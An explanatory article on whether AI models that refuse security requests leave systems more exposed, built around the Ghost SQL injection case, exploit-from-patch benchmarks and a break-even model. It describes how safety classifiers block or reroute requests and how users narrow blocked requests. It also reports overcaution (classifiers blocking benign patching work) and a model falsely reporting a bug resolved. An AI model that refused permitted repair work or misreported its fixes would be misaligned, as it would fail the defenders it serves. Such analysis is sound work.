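# Does an AI model that refuses to help fix security flaws leave systems more exposed than one that helps?

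## How security flaws get fixed, and how AI models refuse to help

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read a stranger's password. Software makers fix a vulnerability with a patch, which is a change to the program. Attackers take advantage of one with an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the mistake to steal, cause damage or take control. Patching and exploiting a vulnerability both start with knowing where the mistake is and what triggers it.

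AI models that write code, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, can now do much of the work of both fixing security flaws and exploiting them, so their developers make them refuse some security requests. A refusal may prevent an attacker from getting an exploit, but it may also leave a flaw unfixed because the person who wanted to fix it got no help.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

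Ghost is a program for running blogs and news sites. It keeps articles, users and passwords in a database and fetches them with commands in SQL, the usual language for databases. One small function in Ghost took text from the web address a visitor requested and pasted it directly into an SQL command. The text was supposed to be tag names, but a visitor who put SQL there instead could get the database to run it. Programmers call this kind of flaw SQL injection.

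A security researcher at Anthropic found the flaw with Claude on 15 February 2026. According to *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, Anthropic's public entry on the case, Claude also wrote a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that shows a flaw is real. The researcher ran it on a private copy of Ghost. Without logging in, it read the administrator's email address, a scrambled form of the password and a secret key that gives full control of the site. The researcher sent all this to Ghost's developers the same day, and they released a short patch on 16 February. Ghost now sends the database a command with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as an instruction.

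Thousands of people may have to act on a flaw like this, so they need a common name for it. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly known vulnerabilities, provides one, called a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish a record for each. GitHub, the site that hosts Ghost's code, reserved the number CVE-2026-26980 on 17 February and published the record on 20 February. The CVE Program's *Ghost has a SQL Injection in its Content API* (2026) lists versions 3.24.0 through 6.19.0 as vulnerable and 6.19.1 as fixed. In a note added the same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported no exploitation so far but said that a criminal could automate an attack.

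Within five days, Ghost's users had a repaired version and a public warning, but many of them did nothing. XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company Qianxin, reports in *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026) that on 7 May it noticed someone using the flaw to steal administrators' keys and add malicious code to articles. The code showed readers a fake "verify you are human" page that tricked them into running malware. XLab had counted 156 hijacked sites by 10 May and more than 700 by 17 May. Harvard and Oxford were among those affected. At least two groups were hijacking sites, and on some sites one group replaced the other's code within a day. XLab wrote to the victims it could reach, but the vast majority never replied.

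The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can exploit a flaw on a particular system. It opens when the owner installs a version that contains the flaw and closes when the owner installs the patch, so each Ghost site had its own window. The window closed on 16 February for sites that updated that day, but it was still open about 80 days later for the sites in XLab's count.

An owner who installs a fix late may also be worse off after it comes out than before. Perhaps nobody knew of the Ghost flaw before February, but afterwards anyone could read the patch and try to work out the flaw from it. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or the patch alone. This makes the Ghost case hard to use as evidence for either side. If nobody had found the flaw in February, those 700 sites might have got through May unharmed, or an attacker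 might have found it first, when there was no patch to install.

Installing the patch does not undo a theft that has already happened. A stolen key may still work, so XLab tells owners to upgrade, replace every key and password, and clean the altered articles.

### Finding, fixing and testing

To fix a security flaw, someone finds suspicious code, checks whether an attacker could exploit it, changes it and tests the change. If the test fails, they go back to the code. Testing has to establish both that the program still works and that the flaw is gone. The tests that Ghost's developers published with their patch mostly cover the program's normal behavior. They check that a list of tags still comes back in the right order and that the function now passes the visitor's text separately. None of them replays the attack, so someone has to run the proof of concept against the patched version to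 confirm that the attack fails.

A competent programmer can tell that the fix for a flaw as simple as Ghost's is safe by reading the new code. Reading is not enough for harder flaws, because a patch may stop the one input described in the report but leave another way to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives an example from general debugging. Users of a popular package manager, a tool that installs other software, had patched a bug but missed an edge case. Claude Opus 5 found the root cause and fixed that case too, while a competing model fixed only the symptom and reported the bug resolved. The anecdote comes from the model's vendor, and the bug may have had nothing to do with security, but defenders run a proof of concept to catch this kind of false report.

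A proof of concept also helps at the start of the loop, by showing a busy developer that a report is worth reading. An attacker can build on the same few lines of code. A model that will write patches but not exploits therefore gives defenders no help with the checking and testing steps. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that ordinary users may patch known issues with the company's models, but that safety systems may interrupt "exploit validation".

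### The ways a model can withhold help

In the most familiar form of refusal, the developer trains the model on examples of what to decline, and the model then writes the refusal itself. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, learned to refuse requests to steal credentials. A developer can also try to keep the model from gaining the skill. Anthropic deliberately did not train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but the model still got much better at them as its general ability grew. It came close to Mythos 5, the company's strongest security model at the time, at finding vulnerabilities, though it stayed far behind at exploiting them.

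A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that reads the exchange and blocks it if the content looks risky. The developer decides how cautious it should be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic chose a looser setting for Opus 5 and expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than on Fable 5.

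Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says these classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. An engineer who opens a bug report containing attack code could be blocked even when asking an innocent question. After many flagged security requests from an account, OpenAI may also run extra checks for a time on everything the account sends to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. If an answer fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

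In other cases, a weaker model answers the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported this arrangement when Fable 5 came out in June. When the classifiers on Fable 5 block a request about offensive security techniques, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic expects Opus to answer most legitimate requests of this kind helpfully, although Opus's own safeguards may block them again.

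Developers give users and businesses some say in what happens when a request is flagged. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn off automatic model switching, in which case the conversation pauses at a flagged message. For businesses building products on Claude, flagged requests stop unless the business has turned switching on. OpenAI used to send suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2 automatically. With GPT-5.6, it may offer the user a button to retry with a faster, less capable model.

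A vague or partial answer is harder to spot than an outright refusal, because there may be no sign that anything is missing. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes training models to "refuse or safely respond" to requests that would enable clear abuse, and a safe response can leave out the operative detail. The developer sets that tendency in training, and the model applies it case by case. Users sometimes narrow their own requests too. OpenAI advises people whose request was blocked to ask for a defensive outcome and omit exploit details that the outcome does not require. Someone who follows this advice may well get a patch but no way to test it.

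Finally, a developer can limit who may use a model. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small group of defenders as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic and OpenAI both now run verified access programmes, which give vetted security workers models that refuse fewer requests.

Governments also influence access to AI models. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, and on 12 June 2026 it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. For nearly three weeks, defenders who relied on Fable 5 could not use it even for routine repairs that its classifiers would have allowed.

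### Four requests that people confuse

People arguing about "security requests" often fail to distinguish four things a user might ask for. All four came up, or could have, with the Ghost flaw.

Ghost's developers could have given a model the faulty function and the researcher's report and asked for a patch. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and counts fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. If a classifier blocks such a request, that is a false refusal, meaning the model developer's own rules allow what was refused.

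In February, the Anthropic researcher looked for unknown flaws by taking a program and asking what was wrong with it. The rules for this kind of search depend on the model and the material. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code, the form that programmers write, but Anthropic says requests to scan binaries, the compiled form that computers run, may be sent to the weaker model. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find.

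A user who asks for a working program that extracts the administrator's key from a Ghost site is asking for an exploit. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block such requests on both Fable 5 and Opus 5. But the same request also describes, fairly precisely, the proof of concept that Ghost's developers received with the vulnerability report.

The last kind is help with an attack in progress. In May the owner of a hijacked site might have pasted in the strange code at the bottom of an article and asked what it did and how to remove it. That request doesn't involve looking for a flaw, but the pasted code is malware. In July 2026 Anthropic listed incident response and malware reverse engineering among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block. By October it was telling users of its generally available models that malware analysis "may be interrupted", so a site owner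 with an intruder on the server can't count on those models for help.

A developer can refuse any one of these and grant the other three, so evidence that a model refuses to write exploits does not show that it refuses to write patches.

### What the comparison is between

The text a model receives rarely proves who wrote it. One of Ghost's developers and a member of the gang that hijacked the 700 sites could paste in the same function, ask the same question and claim the same job. Anthropic says that, for the riskier kinds of work, whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Unless the model's developer has vetted its users beforehand, it must choose one rule for everyone who sends that kind of request.

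The comparison is therefore between a policy of answering a given kind of request from everyone and a policy of withholding help from everyone, in one of the forms above. Each policy affects how many systems have open exposure windows, how long those windows stay open, and how many attackers can use them. Refusing leaves systems more exposed if attackers can do more harm through those windows when the model refuses than when it answers. Single cases, such as a defender who lost a day to a false refusal or an attacker who got a useful answer, don't settle the question, because each policy produces both kinds. A person who is refused may also get the same help from another model, a conventional tool or a colleague.

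## The two arguments, and the calculation that decides between them

Many security workers think refusals leave systems more exposed, while the AI developers who impose refusals think they prevent more harm than they cause. The two groups can disagree even if they agree on every detail of a flaw like Ghost's, because much of the dispute is about what people do after a model refuses to help them.

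### The argument for answering

1. When a model refuses defenders, they fix fewer flaws, or fix them later.
2. An attacker who meets a refusal can get the same help from another model or tool.
3. So refusing keeps exposure windows open while stopping few attacks, and systems end up more exposed.

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer who blogs as techtipsy describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product they were building. Claude found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer points out that criminals don't need anyone's approval, because they can use open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with the refusals removed.

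A senior engineer can type one line by hand, so that refusal probably made little difference. The post also makes a more serious complaint. When attack code for a popular program becomes public, the engineer needs to know whether someone could adapt it to attack the company's services. Claude passes that question to an older model, which also resists. Finding out by hand could take much longer than typing one line, and the services may be open to attack in the meantime.

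Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, argues for both premises in *The safety penalty*. It says that state-sponsored hackers banned by the leading AI companies moved to models on their own machines. Attackers don't have to trick a model into helping, since they can pick one with fewer restrictions, such as the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Cisco Talos says that most defenders don't have that option. The argument depends heavily on this claim, because a defender who can switch models as easily as an attacker loses little from a refusal.

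About 100 security leaders made a related case in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*), but they were protesting against the US government's ban on the whole model, not against refusals.

### The argument for refusing

1. A capable model lets some people carry out attacks that they could not otherwise manage.
2. One attacker can use the same exploit on many systems.
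3. Owners install patches slowly, so a flaw stays useful to attackers long after a repair exists.
4. So answering everyone adds more successful attacks than the extra repairs prevent.

The Ghost hijackings fit the second and third premises well. They aren't evidence for or against the first, because XLab's account doesn't depend on whether a model helped the hijackers.

Anthropic and OpenAI act on this argument when they block exploit requests from the public. They also have a stake in it, because a company whose model helped with a major attack would take much of the blame. But some people without that stake agree. Matt Suiche, a veteran security researcher, complained that Fable 5's filters seemed to react to keywords and treated a request to "write secure code" as security work. Even so, he would rather see a developer start too strict and loosen up than start too loose, according to cnBeta's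 *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026).

The security expert Bruce Schneier has defended a stronger form of withholding. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws, to roughly 50 organisations and kept it from everyone else. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie called it sensible to start with the makers of widely used software, who could then patch before attackers caught up. They also worried about software that such models handle less well, such as the code inside medical devices. An attacker who understands those devices could supply the missing knowledge and use the model to find and exploit flaws. Their remedy was to give more outside specialists access under controlled conditions rather than to refuse everyone.

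Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a more general reason to expect attackers to gain more than defenders. AI has on balance helped defenders so far, according to CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), but the most powerful models increasingly need a lot of computing time for each task. That favours attackers, because a defender has to pay to search every system an attacker might reach, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. Attackers also lose less when an AI system makes a mistake, especially if they don't mind collateral damage. Withers's reasoning supports the premises of the argument for refusing more than its conclusion, because CNAS's main recommendations cover funding AI for defence, testing what models can do and protecting AI developers from theft, but not refusals.

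### The break-even rule

Suppose a model receives many requests of one kind and can't tell who sent them. Let q be the share that come from attackers. Let D be the expected loss that the model prevents by helping one defender, and A the expected loss that it adds by helping one attacker. Out of every request, on average, answering prevents a loss of (1 − q) × D and adds a loss of q × A. Answering is therefore better when

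(1 − q) × D > q × A, or, rearranged, q < D / (D + A).

The threshold is 50% if an attacker gains as much as a defender (A = D), and 1% if A is 99 times D.

Both quantities break down into parts that someone could in principle measure. D is f × e × v, where f is the extra chance that the defender fixes the flaw in time because the model helped, e is the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw if it stays unfixed, and v is the loss from one compromised system. A is s × n × v, where s is the extra chance that an attack succeeds because of this model and n is the number of systems the attacker then hits. Since v appears in both, it cancels out, and the threshold becomes

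(f × e) / (f × e + s × n).

In this illustrative example, the model's help raises a defender's chance of a timely fix by ten percentage points (f = 0.10), attackers exploit 1.4% of unfixed flaws (e = 0.014), and a successful attacker hits ten systems (n = 10). The model's help also raises an attacker's chance of success by five percentage points (s = 0.05). D is then 0.0014v and A is 0.5v, so the threshold is about 0.28%. Answering a batch of 1,000 requests is therefore better than refusing it only if at most two of them come from attackers.

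If attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, so that this model adds only a tenth of a percentage point to their chances (s = 0.001), the threshold rises to about 12%. But defenders may be able to get help elsewhere too. If that cuts their gain from this model to one percentage point (f = 0.01), the threshold falls back to about 1.4%.

| Extra chance of a timely fix (f) | Extra chance that an attack succeeds (s) | Answering is better if attackers send fewer than |
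|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.3% of requests |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 12% of requests |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.4% of requests |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03% of requests |

The highest threshold is more than 400 times the lowest, and the rows differ only in how easily attackers and defenders could replace the model. The argument for answering assumes the second row, where attackers have good substitutes and defenders don't. The argument for refusing fits the first row or the last. Someone who says that refusals are pointless because the help is available everywhere is describing the third row, where refusing does little harm or good.

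There is some evidence that defenders can get help elsewhere. Aisle, a security company, combines commercial models with open-source ones that it has trained on its own expertise. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, says in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that this setup finds bugs in well-defended code at a fraction of the cost of the strongest models. Schneier on Security reports that Aisle also reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller public models. These alternatives lower f, at least for a defender with Aisle's skills, but they also lower s, because a skilled attacker could assemble the same tools. This evidence applies much less to the owner of a small Ghost site, who may know of only one chatbot and have no security engineer to ask.

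The value of e is also uncertain. The 1.4% figure is close to the share of published flaws that attackers exploit somewhere, but the chance that someone attacks a particular unpatched system may be much lower. That chance may be much higher for a flaw like Ghost's, where an attack is easy to automate.

### What the rule leaves out

In the worked example, one defender protects one system, but a patch from Ghost's developers would protect every site that installed it. If help with one patch protects 1,000 systems, and each has the same 1.4% chance of an attack, D rises to 1.4v. Even with s at 0.05, answering is then better until about 74% of requests come from attackers. An attacker can also use one answer against many systems. With n set to 700, the number of hijacked Ghost sites, the 12% threshold in the second row drops to 0.2%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether most defenders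 asking for help maintain widely used software or look after a single site.

The rule also doesn't cover when to answer. When a new model is well ahead of its rivals, attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, and software makers have not yet fixed the flaws it can find. Six months later, other models may have caught up and many of the patches may be out, so it could make sense to refuse a request in April but answer it in October.

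Averages also hide very large losses. A thousand defaced blogs might have the same expected loss as one hospital that can't treat patients for a week, but many people would accept a lot more defacement to avoid the hospital outage. And because attackers choose their targets, v may be larger for the systems they hit than for those a typical defender protects. In that case v no longer cancels, and the threshold falls.

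Finally, q is not fixed. It counts requests rather than people, so one attacker with an automated tool could outnumber hundreds of engineers. A developer that starts answering exploit requests will probably attract more attackers, and one that refuses too much will lose defenders first if they have less patience for workarounds. q also differs between kinds of request. If the threshold is 1%, q might be above it for exploits and well below it for patches, which would justify refusing to write exploits but not refusing to write patches.

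### The older dispute over finding flaws

Long before AI models could read code, security researchers had a similar argument about whether finding and publishing flaws makes systems safer, given that publication also informs attackers. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the engineer Eric Rescorla compared what happens when a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and reports it with what happens when the researcher keeps quiet.

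If the researcher reports it, the software maker publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw, and they break into systems whose owners have not installed the patch. Call that loss P. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no loss at all. But with some probability r an attacker finds the same flaw independently and exploits it in secret, causing a hidden loss H. Eventually someone notices, the flaw becomes public, and the loss P follows anyway. Reporting is better only if

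r × (H + P) > P.

This has much the same form as the break-even rule. Reporting causes a sure loss now and prevents a possible loss later, so it does more good than harm only if rediscovery is likely enough. If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, the probability of rediscovery, r, has to exceed 50%.

Rescorla then tried to estimate r from a US government database of vulnerabilities. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, new ones should become harder to find. The data showed little sign of that. Even on assumptions that favoured reporting, the number of remaining flaws took years to halve, and Rescorla could not rule out the possibility that it was not falling at all. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, two people will rarely find the same one, so r is close to zero and publishing each flaw just gives attackers something new to use.

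Delay also matters, because most people would prefer a loss later to the same loss now, even if somebody were certain to rediscover every flaw. Rescorla applied economists' discount rates of 3% to 12% a year and found that an attacker's discovery would have to cause 12% to 52% more loss than a researcher's before reporting was worthwhile.

Andy Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), reached a different result with better data. Rescorla's database often recorded the wrong date for when a flaw first entered a program. Ozment and Schechter searched the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and dated by hand 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years. Reports of flaws present at the start fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The stock of these old flaws was shrinking slowly, and people took at least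 2.6 years to report half of those found during the study. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both became more secure.

OpenBSD is a favourable case. Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking, so fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or less effort. In 2026 Mythos found a bug in OpenBSD that had survived 27 years of unusually careful review, so some flaws had been beyond the reach of the people searching.

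### How often two people find the same flaw

When a critic on a mailing list objected that researchers often find the same flaws, Rescorla (2004) replied that the rate of rediscovery was an open question. Two studies estimated that rate in 2017.

For their RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 exploits that a private group had built for flaws without a public patch. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public.

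Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used software makers' records to count how often two separate parties reported the same serious flaw. Across more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, the rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first.

In Rescorla's inequality, a rediscovery rate of 12.7% means that reporting is worthwhile only if secret attacks do about seven times as much damage as public ones. The required ratio rises to about sixteen at RAND's one-year rate and falls to one and a half at the 14-year rate. The comparison is rough because neither study could include attackers who found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues could also count repeat reports only between the first report and the public patch, after which people have little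 reason to report the flaw again. Attackers may well find the same flaws more often than these rates indicate.

These rates also come from people using the tools of 2002 to 2017. If thousands of people point the same model at the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about fuzzers, programs that feed software junk input until it crashes: attackers are more likely to use such a tool when it is widely available. A higher rediscovery rate strengthens the case for helping defenders, because attackers are more likely to find an unfixed flaw anyway. It doesn't settle what to do about a model that could find flaws no other tool can, because if that model answers everyone, attackers and defenders will find the same flaws by using it.

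Rescorla's objection applies mainly to requests to search for unknown flaws in widely used software. By late February anyone could read about the Ghost flaw, so helping a site owner install the patch gave attackers nothing new. The engineer who wanted a one-line fix for a private product was not going to publish anything. Rescorla accepted that the calculation changes when someone can repair a flaw without disclosing it, and thought that faster, automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive because it would do less damage. Likewise, the sooner owners install patches, the more useful an AI's help with repairs is and the less attackers gain from learning about the flaws.

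### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Scholars of war use the term offence-defence balance for how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. A common rule of thumb in land warfare is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in computing, but there is no consensus. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine arguments for each side and asked how better AI would change them. Lohn found no single answer, and also doubts that one overall balance exists, since people use the term for costs, damage and the likelihood of an attack. Lohn thinks it more useful to ask whether a technology shifts the advantage toward attackers or defenders.

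Some of the arguments on Lohn's list conflict. An attacker needs only one success, but an attacker who gets through one barrier usually meets another. Security teams rely on the second point when they build several layers of protection, a strategy called defence in depth. After Anthropic reported an AI-assisted hacking campaign, Lohn argued in an op-ed that attackers who can adapt and work at large scale may defeat this strategy (summarised in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, 2025). In the break-even rule, that would raise both s and n. According to an essay in Lawfare, however, automation should change least where the stakes are highest, in attacks by states on large organisations, because big networks produce more data for defensive AI to learn from. The essay's evidence ends in early 2025, before models like Mythos.

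The balance may also depend on how advanced the technology is. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that more investment in security tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both already invest a lot. For example, suppose attackers and defenders each find a share p of a program's flaws, independently of each other, and defenders fix everything they find. The share known only to attackers is then p × (1 − p), which is 9% when each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25% when each finds half, and 9% again when each finds nine tenths. Giving everyone better models could therefore make systems more exposed at first and less exposed later.

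Only systems whose owners install the fixes benefit. If a site never updates, attackers can use every flaw they find, and its exposure keeps rising as p increases. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about access: if AI makes attackers and defenders better by the same factor, the effects don't cancel for someone who gets none of the defensive help. A small organisation could be in that position because a model refused to help it, or because nobody there had asked for help or had time to install a patch.

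## Why a request to repair code is hard to tell from a request to attack it

A model has to find a security flaw to repair it, and anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaw was. In Ghost's case, someone who knows SQL can work out from the few changed lines what an attacker would type. Anyone who asks for a patch therefore learns where the program is weak, whatever they plan to do next.

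The difficulty of telling a repair request from an attack request matters most when nobody has reported the flaw. The user may then be the only person who knows about it, and could either report it or use it to attack everyone else who runs the program.

### What attackers learn from a published patch

An N-day is a flaw that is publicly known and has a patch, which some system owners have not yet installed. Attackers can study an N-day by patch diffing, which means comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. If the new version checks the length of an input, for example, the old version probably accepted inputs that were too long. The attacker then looks for an input that reaches that code and crashes the old version. The last and hardest step is to turn the crash into control of the machine.

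An attacker can also use the new version to check their progress. An input that crashes the old program but not the new one has almost certainly triggered the flaw that the patch removed.

Patch diffing is often harder than the Ghost example suggests. Many programs reach users only in compiled form, without the names and comments that help people read code, and a new version may contain many unrelated changes. In *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a test that uses 100 real flaws from open-source programs, the median fix came with about 1,000 changed lines in 30 files. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) points out that many security updates for Linux only add limits or extra checks for conditions that an attacker would struggle to bring about. Still, researchers showed in 2008 that a program could sometimes build an exploit from a patch.

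### How quickly AI models build exploits from patches

Attackers used to need weeks to exploit an N-day, a flaw that has already been publicly disclosed. The WannaCry malware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) collected these figures in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* and then measured how fast Anthropic's models could exploit N-days.

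The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave six models 18 recent patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, along with its unpatched and patched versions. They turned off the models' safeguards and gave them no internet access. They then gave models 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. An exploit counted only if it worked on the unpatched version, and in the Windows test it also had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

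Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, ran a similar test on the Linux kernel but stopped at the proof of concept, an input that makes the old kernel crash. Wijayadi and colleagues gave models only compiled programs and scored both steps. The results for the best model in each test were:

| Patches | Best model | Flaws triggered | Working exploits | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
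| 18 for Firefox (Xiao and colleagues) | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | First exploit in under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours |
| 21 for Windows (Xiao and colleagues) | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 | About $2,000 per exploit |
| 100 for the Linux kernel (Pu and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56 | Not tested | 12 minutes and $2.49 per successful crash, on average |
| 100 for compiled open-source programs (Wijayadi and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | About 2 hours and $28 per attempt |

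Software makers can't easily get a patch to users that fast. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts fixes in its public source code before it releases the updated browser, and the median wait for the 18 patches was 19 days. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had the first exploit more than two weeks before users could get the fix. Linux is even slower. Pu and colleagues report that a fix often takes dozens of days to get from the main kernel to the versions people use.

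Most models were much better at triggering a flaw than at exploiting it. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the Windows flaws and exploited none. In the test by Wijayadi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 flaws and exploited six, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none. A defender who wants to test a patch usually needs only the trigger, so a model's developer could in principle allow proofs of concept and block full exploits. But finding a trigger is much of the work of building an exploit, and an attacker might use a second model or a skilled person to do the rest.

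All these figures come from controlled settings. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, outside the full browser. Wijayadi and colleagues compiled their programs without some standard protections. When they turned those protections on for the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, the model exploited only two of them again, although some of the drop may be chance. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

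Wijayadi and colleagues also tested how much the patch itself helps by giving GPT-5.6 the same 20 tasks with and without the new version of the program. With it, the model triggered 18 flaws instead of 11 and exploited five instead of two. The difference of three exploits could easily be luck, because the model's results varied a lot from run to run. They also read the records of all 26 successful attacks by the three models, and in 17 of them something in the patch had pointed to the flaw that the model exploited.

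By November 2026, OpenAI was doing this kind of work on a much larger scale. One of its automated systems reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and produced 948 exploits that give an ordinary user full control, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). The work cost $1.2 million in total, or about $1,270 per exploit.

Criminals have started to automate the process too. Google's threat analysts found a server running a system called exploit_agent, which compared popular web applications before and after each patch, drafted an exploit for any likely flaw and ran it without human approval. The system used several leading commercial models as well as models on the attacker's own machines (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The server also held data stolen from victims.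 Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*), so it is unclear how well the method works.

Owners may have very little time to fix a flaw. When two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, became public in late August 2026, attackers were already exploiting them. Security researchers used AI to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations. The company tracking it believes the attackers also used AI to build their exploits.

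The first PaperCut attackers didn't need a patch to study, and they weren't unusual. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that attackers exploit a flaw seven days before the patch on average, though that average can hide a wide spread. Garrity, in *State of Exploitation 2026*, found that attackers first exploited about 29% of known exploited flaws on or before the day of their official publication, and the other 71% or so later. Even when one group exploits a flaw before the patch, the patch can lead many others to exploit it too.

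Attackers may not need to see a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a blogger whose AI agents found a flaw in open-source software from only a rough idea of what the flaw involved, before a public patch existed. If that is common, software makers can't protect users just by keeping a patch secret until release day.

A model's refusal to write patches does not stop patch diffing, because attackers get the patches from software makers, though a refusal to write exploits may slow some attackers down. Since owners now have days or hours rather than weeks to install a patch, a model that helps them do it sooner is more useful than it used to be.

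### Where Anthropic draws the line

In July 2026 Anthropic published the rules that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to follow. They sort security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system to test its security), finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
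| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some false refusals will occur |

Some security work is "dual use", meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, such as testing whether their antivirus software can be evaded. It blocks these uses anyway because it thinks attackers would gain far more from them than defenders would.

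Anthropic takes a different view of finding flaws, citing a long-standing belief among security workers that defenders gain more than attackers when somebody finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. Rescorla disputed that belief. It also applies only to flaws that are reported, and a model's user doesn't have to report anything.

A simple request to repair a file can fall into several of the categories. If the user names a flaw that someone has already found, the request is benign. If the user names no flaw, the model has to look for one. It might find a common mistake that any competing model would also notice, which is low-risk dual use, or one that only a few experts could have spotted, which is high-risk. The user may not know which kind of flaw is in the file, so even an honest description of the task wouldn't show which category applies.

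Anthropic's classifiers can also analyze the model's answer, so they don't have to classify everything before the model responds. But they would then have to estimate how hard the flaw would be for other models to find, and the code doesn't contain that information.

### The safety margin as a threshold

A simple classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks everything above a cut-off. Some legitimate requests look riskier than some attackers' requests, so any cut-off will block some defenders, miss some attackers, or both.

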